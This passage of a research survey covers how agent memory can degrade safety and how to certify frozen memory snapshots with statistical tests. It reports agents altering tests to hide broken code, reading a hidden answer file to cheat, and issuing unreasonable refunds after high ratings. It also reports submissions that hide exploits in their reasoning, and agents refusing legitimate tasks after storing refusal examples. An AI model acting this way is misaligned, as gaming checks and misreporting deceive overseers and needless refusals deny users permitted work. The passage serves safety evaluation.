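Shao and colleagues compared having the strategies in memory with having an empty memory, so their result doesn't separate the effect of the strategies' content from the effect of adding more coding text to the prompt. Telling the agent to treat memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to only 66.9%.

No score was wrong in the chores that Liang and colleagues used. Updating an outdated test was the right repair, and the harm came from applying that lesson to a different situation. In 50 further cases, the test was correct and the code was broken, for example a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. With its notes on the chores, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test to hide the fault in 82% of attempts, compared with 3% without memory and under 1% with transcripts of the same chores.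 An agent that scored itself by passing tests would record those attempts as successes. But transcripts did about as much damage as notes when Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to apply a batch of reviewed decisions with one harmful item. The experimenters loaded the memory automatically, so a similarity threshold might have excluded some notes, but a note about repairing tests would probably pass it when the new task was another test repair.

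The decline can be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when safety collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had just issued an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Ten queries are a small sample, and the highly rated refund is a plausible but unproven cause of the collapse. A separate test used 40 hand-written histories in which a shortcut had earned good ratings. Seven models took the shortcut in 71.8% of cases on average when they had these histories in memory, and never took it without memory.

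In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid the answer to a word game in a file and had agents play ten games in a row with memory of the earlier ones. Three models sometimes read the file, and once a model had read it, it almost always did so again. Two other models never read it. Because that memory included the file's location, the repetition doesn't show that the agents had also become more willing to cheat.

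Measuring a trend like this requires a control without memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu et al., 2026) ran an assistant on emails from the energy company Enron. Violations such as leaks of private information accumulated even without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company neared collapse. The researchers therefore saved a read-only copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and tested each copy on the same 40 requests. In two simulated offices, violations caused by memory reached 30–50% for designs that search the whole history, and often stayed at 10–20% for one that kept only recent items. The requests had already caused violations in a pilot, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

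*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models over three rounds, starting with memories that already contained misleading advice. When simulated users praised risky shortcuts, the published results average 75% unsafe responses in the first round (the paper's text gives 71.6%), 85% in the second and 88% in the third. Without this feedback, they average 76%, 80% and 80%. Part of the rise may come from the requests themselves. On tasks using tools, Qwen3-32B's unsafe responses rose from 78.3% to 89.2% without any memory, almost exactly as they did with one. Memory clearly mattered on questions asking for advice. In the first round, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 67.0% of these questions with the memory and 27.3% without it.

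Storing examples of caution can instead make an agent refuse legitimate tasks. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 14.8% of legitimate tasks with 20 examples of refusals in its context, up from none without them, while Qwen3-30B refused only 0.8%. A safety test that counted only harmful actions would miss these refusals.

### How much damage can a few false scores do?

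Offline reinforcement learning has bounds for datasets in which some records are false. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that if a share $\epsilon$ of the data is corrupted, the learned policy can fall short of the best one by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\xi},$$

where $\xi$ measures how well the data cover the least-covered combinations of features. The remaining factors depend on the length of the task and the noise in the rewards. This gap remains even with unlimited data.

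Coverage matters because the false records may all concern the same action. If 1% of all records are false and 2% are about refunds, half of the refund records could be false. These theorems allow for false records being placed where they do the most damage, so they cover deliberate tampering as well as accidental scoring mistakes.

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) bounds the extra error by a multiple of $\zeta/n$, where $\zeta$ is the total amount of corruption in $n$ records, and shows that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Sampling error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so corruption doesn't change the overall rate if $\zeta$ grows no faster than $\sqrt{n}$, which is roughly 100 units of corruption for 10,000 records. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) finds a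 similar dependence on corruption and coverage for a learner that first builds a model of its environment.

The bounds get worse when coverage is weaker. For learning from human preferences, *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) gives an error bound nearly proportional to $\epsilon$ when the data cover everything. Under two weaker coverage conditions, the bound becomes proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ or, for small $\epsilon$, to $\epsilon^{1/4}$. For $\epsilon = 1\%$, these terms are about 0.01, 0.10 and 0.32 before multiplying by the other factors in the bounds.

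Retrieval is more vulnerable to false scores because each decision uses only a few records. Suppose the agent averages the scores of five neighbours, all between 0 and 1. One false success can raise the average by up to 0.2, even if every other record is correct. If 1% of records are false successes, spread at random, about 5% of lookups will include at least one. A retriever that ranks by score will return them more often because, like lucky records, they have inflated scores.

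Averaging over 50 neighbours would limit the effect of one false score to 0.02, but the extra neighbours would be less similar to the current task. A median of five scores can tolerate two false ones when the other three agree. With pass-or-fail scores, however, the median shows only whether most attempts succeeded, so success rates of 60% and 100% give the same median. If the agent puts records straight into the prompt instead of averaging their scores, a single false success might change the action completely.

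The limits on logit corrections and on the share of tasks that use memory still hold when scores are wrong or harm is rare, because they don't depend on the scores.

### Testing a snapshot on fresh tasks

Thomas and colleagues took a more direct approach in 2015 with *high-confidence policy improvement*. As *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) describes it, the learner uses one part of the data to propose new policies and a separate part to test them. It returns the best candidate that passes, or the existing policy if none does. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020), the algorithm guarantees that the probability of proposing a policy below the required performance is at most $\delta$, regardless of how the designer tunes its settings.

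The test can use importance-weighted data from the policy already in use, as in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022). Those data contain no evidence about new records, so it is simpler to freeze a copy of the memory and retrieval policy and run it on new tasks. Zhang and colleagues did this with MemRL to measure success, and the same design can measure harm.

If a snapshot causes harm on a share $h$ of tasks, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ independent tests is $(1-h)^n$. For $h = 1\%$ and $n = 300$, this is $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$, so 300 tests without harm put the harm rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The calculation doesn't depend on how the agent learned, how old its records are or whether its scores are right. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 15,000 tests without harm to give the same result.

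The choice of statistical test matters when harm is rare. The experiments in *Multi-Objective SPIBB* use Student's t-test, which assumes that average returns follow a normal distribution. If all 300 tests are clean, the measured variance is zero, and the t-test gives an upper bound of exactly zero on the harm rate. But a snapshot with a harm rate of 0.5% would produce 300 clean tests 22% of the time.

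A series of updates needs stricter tests, because each one is another chance for a harmful snapshot to pass by luck. To cover 100 successive updates at the same overall confidence, each must have an error probability of $0.05/100 = 0.0005$, which takes

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.0005)}{\ln(0.99)} \approx 756$$

clean tests per update. If the designer doesn't know how many updates there will be, the $k$-th can have an error probability of $0.05/(k(k+1))$, and the 100th update then needs about 1,216.

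Good snapshots will also fail sometimes. A snapshot with a harm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, has a 74% chance of passing 300 tests but only a 47% chance of passing 756. The designer can decide in advance to allow one harmful outcome, but a single snapshot then needs 473 tests instead of 300. Extending a test after seeing a failure, or repairing the memory and reusing the same tasks, would invalidate the calculation.

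A snapshot can pass the test with a harm rate just below 1%, which would mean almost 100 harmful outcomes in 10,000 tasks. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests with no harmful outcomes for one snapshot, or about 7,600 per snapshot for 100 snapshots.

### The conditions behind the number

The bound requires a memory that stays frozen after the test, tasks drawn from the same distribution as in deployment, a reliable harm detector and independent runs.

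Freezing has to cover everything that affects behaviour, including the model, the retrieval settings and the tools. Blocking new records would not be enough for MemRL, because it also changes its stored utilities after every task.

The task distribution matters most when harm is concentrated in a rare kind of task. If 0.5% of requests involve refunds and the agent mishandles all of them, the overall harm rate is only 0.5%, and the snapshot has the same 22% chance of passing 300 tests. An engineer who knows that refunds are dangerous should run 300 tests on refund requests alone to get a separate bound for them, though this doesn't help with dangers nobody thought of. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) presents a method for training language models. Its guarantee similarly requires the mix of prompts to stay the same after training.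 The method also measures harm with a learned cost model, so it limits only the harm that this model detects.

A detector that misses harm weakens the bound. If it catches only half of harmful outcomes, 300 tests without an alarm show a harm rate below 2%, not 1%. People also need to review the alarms, because if the detector has a 1% false-alarm rate, a harmless snapshot has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 tests without one.

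Refusal rates are a poor measure of harm. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-6-Luna refused 46.0% of dangerous requests on its own and gave harmful answers to 2.7%. As part of a drug-research agent, it refused only 8.7% but gave harmful answers to 1.3%. An agent's written reasoning isn't reliable either. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes submissions that contained an exploit while the reasoning left it out or presented it as legitimate.

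It is better to check what the agent did. In tests of agents with access to a computer's files, Al-Tawaha and colleagues planted unique passwords and searched the agents' replies, files and tool logs for them. None of the agents flagged the exposure. The search catches every verbatim copy in those places, but it covers only one kind of harm.

The tests are independent only if each one uses a new task. Running 30 tasks ten times each gives less information about the full range of tasks than running 300 different tasks once. The tests must also run in read-only mode, so that no test leaves a record that affects the next.

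### Releasing memory in stages

The certificate covers only the memory snapshot that was tested, so it no longer holds once the agent writes to memory again. In the customer-service simulation, one rewarded refund may have been enough to change the agent's behaviour.

An engineer can sometimes extend the certificate instead of repeating the test. If a new record changes the prompt on at most 2% of tasks, a harm rate that was below 1% stays below 3%. These increases add up, so after a few records the bound is too high to be useful.

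A staged release avoids the problem. The agent serves customers from a tested snapshot and writes new records to a separate copy. At intervals, the engineer freezes that copy and tests it on fresh tasks. The copy replaces the live snapshot only if it passes. For an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day, running 756 tests before each release would add about 11% to its workload with weekly releases and 76% with daily ones. The agent learns more slowly, but between releases all its episodes come from a single policy, as many of the offline theorems require.

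Smaller checks can remove bad records before the full test. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), an agent temporarily applies a proposed lesson and compares its results on the same tasks with and without the lesson. Some of these tasks check whether the lesson transfers, some are meant to refute it, and others check whether it damages existing abilities. The agent then keeps, revises or rejects the lesson. This filter is useful, but a few checks on each lesson can't show that harm is rare across all tasks. Lessons that pass separately may also interact badly.

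Shao and colleagues recommend testing safety before each update, saving versions and keeping a working way to restore them. Rolling back to a tested snapshot restores its certificate if the model, tools and mix of tasks haven't changed. It also removes every later record that a faulty one influenced, while deleting only the faulty record would leave those in place. Rolling back can't recover a refund the agent has already paid.
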